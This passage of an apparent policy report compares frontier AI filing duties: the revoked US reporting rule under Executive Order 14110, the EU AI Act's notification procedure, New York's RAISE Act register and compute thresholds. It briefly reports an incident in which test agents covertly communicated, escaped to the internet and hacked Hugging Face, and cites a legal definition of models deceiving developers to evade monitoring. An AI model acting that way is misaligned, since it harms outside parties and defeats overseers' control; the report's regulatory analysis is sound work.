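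Licensing may also prevent less harm than its supporters expect. Developers abroad may ignore it. Guha and colleagues suggest that the risk of biological weapons may come mainly from poorly regulated laboratories, which a license for AI models would not affect. If a license made people careless about a dangerous model that had passed its tests, *a* could even be lower than *b*, and licensing would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

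The formula works poorly when the possible loss is very large. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will give *L* an enormous value, and the formula will then favor a license even if *p* is tiny, as long as *a* is at least slightly larger than *b*. The same reasoning would favor a total ban. Carpenter and Ezell warn against such decision rules. They argue that a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines the worst case must also consider how people would respond to it.

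Irreversible harm deserves extra weight in the choice between registration and licensing. A legislature can usually start with a register, learn from the filings whether the danger is greater than it thought, and require a license later. That plan fails if nobody can recover from the first serious accident.

The formula can also give different answers for different activities. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, registration with a power of suspension may well be enough. A license is much easier to justify for publishing the parameters of a model that has given testers substantial help with designing a biological weapon, because officials have specific evidence of danger and could not recall the model later. It is less clear whether protecting models from theft during training calls for a license. Inspectors can check locks and access controls without predicting how a model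 will behave, but *AI Model Registries* lists cybersecurity at AI companies among the areas where standards are still immature.

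## The US federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025 and why it ended

The United States introduced a reporting duty for frontier AI before it had any standards on which to base a license. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. Commerce surveyed companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting cycle that September. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

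### What the order required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

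Developers would have struggled to apply that definition before training, so the order also set numerical thresholds to use until Commerce chose its own. The 2024 proposed rule kept the main threshold and changed some of the others.

| Trigger | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
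| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with network links over 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits a second |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. About 530 of the A100 chips described earlier could reach it in a week at their rated speed, so the duty could have applied to a university laboratory.

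Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held each model's parameters, how they secured them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, these reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. But the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report on that subject.

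Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A separate part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. That part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### A defense law as the legal basis

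Congress had not required AI developers to file anything, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War to help the government obtain military supplies. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the act and to study whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier president had delegated this power to Commerce, and Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls.

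According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including a 1994 survey on artificial intelligence.

Because the power came from a defense law, BIS had to justify the duty on defense grounds. In its notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS said officials needed to know whether manufacturers of military equipment would have enough capable models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and whether adversaries might use such models to make weapons. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But that is a consumer protection goal, and the order gave Commerce no power to hold back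 a model that seemed unsafe.

### The proposed rule, step by step

The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons": American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. This definition included universities and nonprofits but not foreign companies that trained their models abroad, even if they sold them to Americans.

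On the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covered person would have had to email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify an answer, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. Failure to comply could have brought civil and criminal penalties, as Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* warned.

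A company that decided in May to start a large training run on September 1 would have to notify BIS by July 15. If BIS sent its questions on July 25, the answers would be due on August 24, eight days before training began. BIS had no deadline for sending the questions, though. The company could also start on time whether or not BIS had read the answers, so the duty was a notification requirement with no period in which BIS could object.

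The quarterly dates allowed some runs to start long before they had to be reported. A company that decided on July 20 to start a run on August 1 would not have had to report it until October 15, when the run was almost eleven weeks old. A drafter could prevent this by also requiring notice a fixed number of days before any unreported run starts.

BIS's questions had to cover the subjects in the order, but the rule let BIS add others. This would have let officials keep up with the technology but left companies unsure what records to keep. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing. That is a long time for a developer that no longer trains frontier models, but the confirmation was a one-line email, and it would have let BIS distinguish a company that had stopped large-scale training from one that was no longer complying.

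BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Zero was possible because, as BIS acknowledged in its notice, the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this by 15 and concluded that BIS expected each company to spend at most 333 hours. But 333 hours is the minimum average, because fewer companies would each spend more of the same total. Five companies, for example, would average 1,000 hours each. At an assumed $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year on reporting, or about 1% of what Anderljung and colleagues estimated a single training run at the threshold would cost.

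### What companies filed

BIS sent its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) calls this survey a pilot.

Major developers and compute providers had sent in their first answers by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The following month, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. Neither document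 gives the number of companies that answered or describes how complete the answers were.

Some of the questions can be inferred from the complaints in SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). SIIA, a trade association representing nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted BIS to ask less about "pauses" in development and more about whether a company had the right safeguards. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model is fit for release, and warned that the benchmarks in the survey would soon be outdated.

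There is no public evidence that the answers changed an official decision. The White House listed the reports themselves as the accomplishment. BIS's notice mentions possible uses, such as deciding whether to stimulate development of certain models or invest in defenses, but no decision that officials had already made with the answers. The survey may have influenced the rule, which tripled the networking speed in the definition of a cluster, although the notice doesn't explain that change.

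This silence is weak evidence that the survey was useless. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense, and any decision about weapons or cyberattacks would probably have been secret too. But the possible uses listed in the notice would also fail the decision test described earlier, because the notice names no responsible official or date for any of them.

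### Objections and replies

BIS received only about 50 comments. The most fundamental objection was that the president lacked the authority to impose the duty. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the duty a misuse of emergency powers when there was no emergency, and objected that the reporting would continue indefinitely. Mehra (2025) makes the argument most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center. Mehra argues that the Defense Production Act exists to make sure that essential materials are available for defense, and that presidents have properly used it for concrete shortages, such as vaccine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas collecting reports about the speculative risks of software has little to do with production.

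Bullock replies that section 705 is broadly worded and that nothing in the act limits it to one-off surveys. Congress has also widened the definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes well outside military production, including sending natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

Bullock's reading of the text is probably the stronger one. Even Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly have derived the reporting duty from section 705. The link to purpose is weaker, because the section covers information needed to administer the act or to study industry's capacity to support defense. Questions about how a company secures its model fit that purpose fairly easily, but questions about whether a chatbot is safe for the public fit less well. Buchanan's remark would have been useful to anyone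 who sued. Bullock thought a suit would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies, and none of them had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

The companies worried more about security. SIIA objected to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) using email, and especially to sending an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. It proposed a secure portal and an isolated database. SIIA also asked BIS to clarify whether the filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt them. BIS had already addressed this in an earlier industry survey, telling companies that their answers were confidential under the act, exempt from such requests and publishable only in aggregate. These promises bind officials but would not stop a hacker. The rule required email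 only for the first notice and let BIS choose how companies would send their detailed answers, so BIS could have adopted a portal for those answers without changing the rule. But even the first notice could be valuable to a competitor, because it would disclose a training run months in advance.

The Chamber argued that a filing would involve engineers, testers, business forecasters and lawyers, and that BIS had underestimated the work. It asked for annual reports, while SIIA would have accepted two a year. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer questions. Bullock thought the rule required little more than an occasional email. That understates the work of answering the questions, but the expense still looks small for companies of this size.

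Annual filing would have hurt officials more than it helped companies. Reports covered only runs planned for the next six months, so a run that began eight months after the annual filing date would go unreported until after it had started. Filing twice a year would fit the six-month horizon, although BIS would learn of changed plans later than with quarterly filing. The trade groups had a stronger case for clearer instructions. They could not tell whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter, because acquiring or developing a cluster triggered the rule, but the notice's introduction referred to continuing reports and updates.

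Omaar (2024), who also doubted that compute was a good measure of risk, raised a different problem in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. Open-source projects may have many informal contributors and no clear owner to report who possesses the model. The rule would have been easier to apply if it had placed the duty on whoever ran the training, since somebody has to control the chips.

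Other commenters wanted a stronger rule. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports, a register of chips and a confidential channel for employees to contact the government. This channel would have given BIS a way to learn what a company had left out of its reports.

### The revocation

Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order. He did so on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The repeal came less than a year after BIS sent out its survey on January 26, 2024. No court had ruled against the duty, and Congress had not voted on it.

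The proposed rule had not taken effect when the revocation removed the order it was meant to carry out. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The revocation did not change section 705 or the older delegation to Commerce, so a later administration could try to use the same authority to survey AI companies. The federal framework of June 2026, however, is voluntary.

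### What a drafter should put in a statute

Because the duty rested on executive authority, it could start quickly but was also easy to end. Few legislatures could have got a survey to companies within three months. But BIS then took more than seven months to propose the permanent rule, and the comment period closed only 101 days before the new president took office. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, because a US agency generally has to take public comment again before repealing one. Bullock warned in October 2024 that a new administration might scrap the proposal, and suggested that Congress would ideally authorize such a system explicitly.

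Even a final rule would have depended on a law that Congress has to renew periodically. Mehra notes that the Defense Production Act lapsed in September 1990 and was due for reauthorization in 2025. A filing duty based on a law written for other purposes can lapse because legislators disagree about another part of that law.

Officials need several years of register entries to compare one generation of models with the next, and a single survey gives them only a starting point. There is also an argument for leaving the duty easy to revoke, because voters had just elected a president who opposed the order, and a light duty that proves useless should not stay in force after its supporters leave office. A statute with a scheduled review after, say, five years would give officials time to test the duty and a set point at which to end it if necessary.

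The statute should set out who must file, when, the penalties and the confidentiality rules, and should state public safety as a purpose if legislators want that. The agency can then write the questions and adjust the thresholds. A government that already has a general power to collect information can use it to run a pilot while the legislature works on the bill. The government should publish what it can about the pilot in aggregate, including how many companies answered, how long answering took them and, in general terms, which decisions the answers informed. Biden's officials published almost none of this, so the survey left legislators with little evidence on whether to make the duty permanent.

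## The filing duties in force in the European Union and New York

The European Union and New York State have both set a filing duty for frontier AI by legislation, so a new leader cannot cancel it by order the way Trump canceled Biden's filing duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report individual models, which then enter a class with extra safety duties. New York requires each large developer to register itself and disclose its owners and contacts, but almost nothing about its models. The European duty has applied since August 2025, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

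### How the EU notification works

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act cover general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's closest equivalent to frontier models. The class is meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can reliably establish this before training, Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can change this threshold without new legislation.

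A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model crosses the threshold or the day it learns that the model will, which is usually earlier. For example, a company that decides on May 4 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations knows then that the model will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by May 18, even if training will last until the autumn. The Act's preamble explains that developers allocate computing power well in advance and can therefore tell before training ends. The notice need only contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, which will mostly be an estimate of training compute.

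The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It might show, for example, that inefficient training had produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. But a company that notifies before training has no finished model to test, so it will not yet have its best evidence. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A drafter who copies this procedure should let developers submit their arguments after training and should set a deadline for officials to reply.

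The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Designation lets officials deal with a developer that never notified, or with a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. The power to designate is probably the part of the European procedure most worth copying.

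Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There seems to be no public figure for how many models developers have notified or the Commission has listed. A complete list ought to be fairly long, because GPT-4 already exceeded the threshold in 2023 and, at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a leading model of 2026 would use roughly 250 times the threshold amount of training compute. The list may grow slowly, though, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

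Article 52 is a notification duty under the two classifying questions, because the developer may proceed if the Commission does not reply and the Commission cannot refuse a notification. The Commission's decision on the developer's arguments determines only which duties apply. A developer whose arguments are rejected may still sell the model, but must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

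### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's power to stop a model comes from other articles of the Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for failing to notify. This combination of a light filing duty and a strong power to intervene later is close to the supervisory authority Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023.

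On August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site. The Commission did not publish the full list. The first request concerned systemic risk, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of several companies' tests.

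It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its stronger powers well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### Does the EU law cover testing before release?

An incident in July 2026 made this question urgent. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal research model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

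The EU AI Act's duties might not apply at all to a research model that its developer never intends to release, however dangerous the model is. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, meaning supplied for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. According to the commentary on Huxiu, the duties to document, test and secure a model all assume that the model is placed on the market.

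The notification rule suggests that the Act covers at least some unreleased models. Developers must notify once they know a model will cross the threshold, and the preamble expects this to happen before training ends. The preamble also treats a developer's own use of a model as placing it on the market, unless that use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights.

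These passages can probably be reconciled for a model on its way to market, since the developer notifies early and the other duties follow. They give much less guidance on a research model that will never be sold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so officials evidently believe they can look into the subject. But a company can answer questions without conceding that the law applies. A drafter can avoid the dispute by specifying that development and internal use trigger the duties. New York's law specifies development and operation.

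### New York's section 1428

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Senate Bill 8828 replaced the act's text in 2026 with a version closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

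Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, which covers the register, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the register's costs (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The definitions in the New York State Senate's bill text use the same thresholds as California's: 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer.

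Because the law uses the word "develop", the duty can begin before release, but only if some of the development takes place in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas and tests it in California does not have to file until it offers the model to New Yorkers. If some of its engineers work on the model from an office in Manhattan, it is probably developing the model partly in New York and must file at once. A national legislature could close most of this gap, but a state can do little about it.

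The disclosure statement has four required parts:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its major owners, which for a private company means everyone with at least 5%, including those who held such a stake in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company means only owners of at least 50%;
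- a first, second and third contact person.

Nothing in this list concerns compute, capabilities, safety tests or even the names of the models, so the statement is almost useless for forecasting or export controls. It is better suited to emergencies, since three contacts make it more likely that officials will reach someone. But the main contact's stated job is to receive inquiries about the act, so a company could reasonably name a compliance lawyer who has no authority to shut down a model. The office that runs the register could fix this without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The same words would let it demand much more from developers, and section 1428 sets no limit.

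A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any reported information changes materially. The section gives no number of days for the update. If a private developer raises money and a new investor ends up with 6% of the company, the statement is immediately out of date, and on a strict reading the company may not run its models in New York until it files again. Officials are unlikely to enforce the rule that way, but a 30-day grace period would have removed the doubt.

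The act sets no fixed filing fee. New York's Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata shares". Section 1428 does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. As a hypothetical example, if the costs were $6 million a year and 12 developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000. Charging the industry protects the register from budget cuts, but it also makes payment a condition of operating lawfully. A developer that disputes its bill may have to pay it before contesting it.

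The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Customers, journalists and rivals can then see if a well-known developer has not filed.

The penalties depend on which duty a developer has broken and who brings the case.

| Breach | Who acts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement, or false information in it | The office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
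| Unpaid share of costs | The office, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| Failure to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own safety framework; false statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general, in a civil suit against a large developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

A year without a statement would cost a developer $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the duty covers. The attorney general might be able to seek more by treating the statement as a required document that the developer failed to send. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to specify what action would follow a failure to register.

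### Is New York's register a license?

Section 1428 describes a registration, although its opening words, which bar a developer from acting without a current statement, could also introduce a licensing law. A developer may begin once it has filed and paid, without waiting for a certificate, an approval or any other reply, and it remains in compliance even if the office never opens the file.

Section 1428 also gives the office no stated power to refuse a filing on safety grounds. It contains no safety standard that a developer must meet to file, no procedure for rejecting a statement and no provision for suspending or revoking one. The office could presumably treat a statement as unfiled if the owners or contacts were missing, but only because the form was incomplete. Its sanctions under the section are financial, and they apply to missing or false statements and unpaid bills. A developer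 that has filed a truthful statement could therefore release a model that officials consider dangerous without breaking section 1428.

Two other powers could complicate this. The outline in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists section 1429 as covering rulemaking authority. A rule that let officials turn away unsafe developers could be challenged, because section 1428 gives them no standard to apply. Under New York's general law on business misconduct, the attorney general can also ask a court to stop a company's repeated illegal acts. That could put pressure on a developer that refuses to file, but it would not help against one that has filed and obeys the rest of the act.

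### What else New York developers must report

Another part of the act requires the information about models that the disclosure statement omits. By the time it releases a model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website that states the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A system card that contains the required information also satisfies this duty.

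A large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule and the office agrees. They are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The duty clearly covers internal use, whereas the EU's definitions leave its coverage in doubt.

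The phrase "any assessment" suggests a weakness similar to one in the 2023 executive order, under which a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. New York partly avoids this problem because each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes in detail how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, and can face a penalty for not following that framework. But each developer writes its own framework, so a vague one could lead to thin summaries.

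All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces none of the fines in the table.

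The act's definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines such a risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

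An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fit this definition poorly. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the agents had deceived their own developer, and lawyers could argue over whether secret communication during a hacking test counts as deception. The office is more likely to learn of such an event from the quarterly summaries, but perhaps three months late. A drafter who wants prompt reports of near misses needs a broader definition, such as one that covers any unauthorized access by a model to another organization's computers.

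New York has better rules for what officials may do with the reports. The office may share them with other government bodies, and they remain exempt from public disclosure. Narayan suggests that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. From January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the act. This will give legislators some evidence of whether the duty is useful, which Biden's officials never gave them for the federal survey.

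### The portal and the people behind it

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. Hochul had announced plans for the office by February 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened the registration portal on November 10 and that large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

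Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only seven weeks before the portal opened. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On November 17, the attorney general created a separate enforcement unit under Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring and will also handle chatbot and privacy cases, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

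One lawyer can probably keep a register of the names and owners of perhaps a dozen companies, but it takes specialists to judge whether a quarterly summary understates the risk from an internal model. The three-person team that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for the UK included two technical experts. New York may get some of that expertise from Binghamton University's new research center, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, Chip Dispatch reports. Staff could soon have more work, since a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would add audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

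The federal government could also block a state statute. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a coalition of state legislators warned Congress against a draft bill that would override such laws. New York's register could therefore end before its first two-year renewals are due.

### Other enacted laws

California's law, in force since January 2026, has no counterpart to section 1428, so developers must file reports but need not register first. The two states' laws are otherwise very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, although California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits,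 which should make it harder for a company to file a reassuring but inaccurate report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces both the New York and Illinois laws to California's approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to manage risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, is closer to a true notification duty, since suppliers must classify their own systems by risk and notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk ones before putting them into use. Because this duty depends on the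 risk of the application, it may well cover a modest medical tool while giving officials little information about a frontier training run.

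## Choosing who must file

The European duty depends on how much compute a model took to train, New York's also depends on the developer's revenue, and Vietnam's depends on the risk of the application. Each duty covers a different group of companies. A legislature could also base the duty on a model's measured capability, the developer's research spending or the ownership of a large computing cluster.

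| Trigger | Who is caught | Who escapes | Cost of checking | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of very large models | Developers of small but capable models | Low | Fast, within a year or two |
| Measured capability | Developers whose models score well on chosen tests | Developers that test little or hide good scores | High, since it takes specialists | Fast, as models outgrow the tests |
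| Revenue or research spending | Large companies | Start-ups and frugal developers | Low for revenue, higher for research spending | More slowly |
| Ownership of a large cluster | Data center owners, including those that train nothing | Developers that rent their chips | Low, since large data centers are hard to hide | Fast, as chips improve |
| Use in a sensitive field | Hospitals, banks, employers and their suppliers | Developers of models not yet in use | High, since there are so many users | Slowly, but it misses new uses |

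These triggers can differ widely in which companies they cover. For example, a hypothetical start-up called Larkfield has $300 million in yearly revenue, spends $800 million a year on AI research, and rents all its chips.

### Estimating training compute

Larkfield plans a model with 1 trillion parameters and will train it on 50 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter on every token. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

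training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Larkfield, that is 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26 operations, which is three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the run would cost around $210 million.

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. If Larkfield's model used a tenth of them, the estimate would fall to 3 × 10^25, below the American threshold. A form that asks for "number of parameters" without specifying which ones could therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

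The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose Larkfield rents 87,000 chips for 100 days, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of the rated speed. Multiplying the number of chips, the seconds, the rated speed and 40% gives about 3 × 10^26 operations, which matches the first estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a wide gap between them may point to a false filing.

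Outsiders estimate training compute much less accurately than developers do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from test scores, but when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for Larkfield's model but not for one near the threshold, so an official needs the developer's own figures.

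### What the count misses

After pre-training, the main stage of training, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of examples. According to Heim and Koessler, this usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. For Larkfield that would be 3 × 10^24 operations, which barely changes the total.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scores well, can take much more computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that all the stages after pre-training take 10 to 20% of the total. At 20%, these stages would add 7.5 × 10^25 operations for Larkfield, bringing its total to 3.75 × 10^26. Larkfield has to file either way, but a rival whose pre-training took 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the American threshold only if the later stages counted.

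Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that developers would find it impractical to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning. This was reasonable in 2024, when the later stages of training used little compute, but the case for leaving them out weakens as developers devote more compute to them. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. California's law counts the later stages, as does the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

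Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. Suppose Larkfield's large model generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and the company uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter of the large model for each token, or 2 × 10^25 in all. The EU preamble suggests counting the compute used to make synthetic training data. On that basis, the small model's total is about 2.2 × 10^25, and Larkfield must notify the Commission. If the compute used to train the large model also counted, the small model would pass the American threshold too.

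No training threshold counts the compute used to run a model after training. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and longer reasoning often improves their answers. If Larkfield's model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning for a hard question, the answer takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. At 100 million such questions a day, the company would use as much compute in 15 days as it used for pre-training, but its figure on the register would not change.

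Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, which in September 2024 beat other leading models in mathematics and coding, largely because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in both subjects. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below even the European threshold.

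### When one company modifies another's model

A filing regime must also specify who files when a second company trains an existing model further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider with duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Those duties cover only the modification, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

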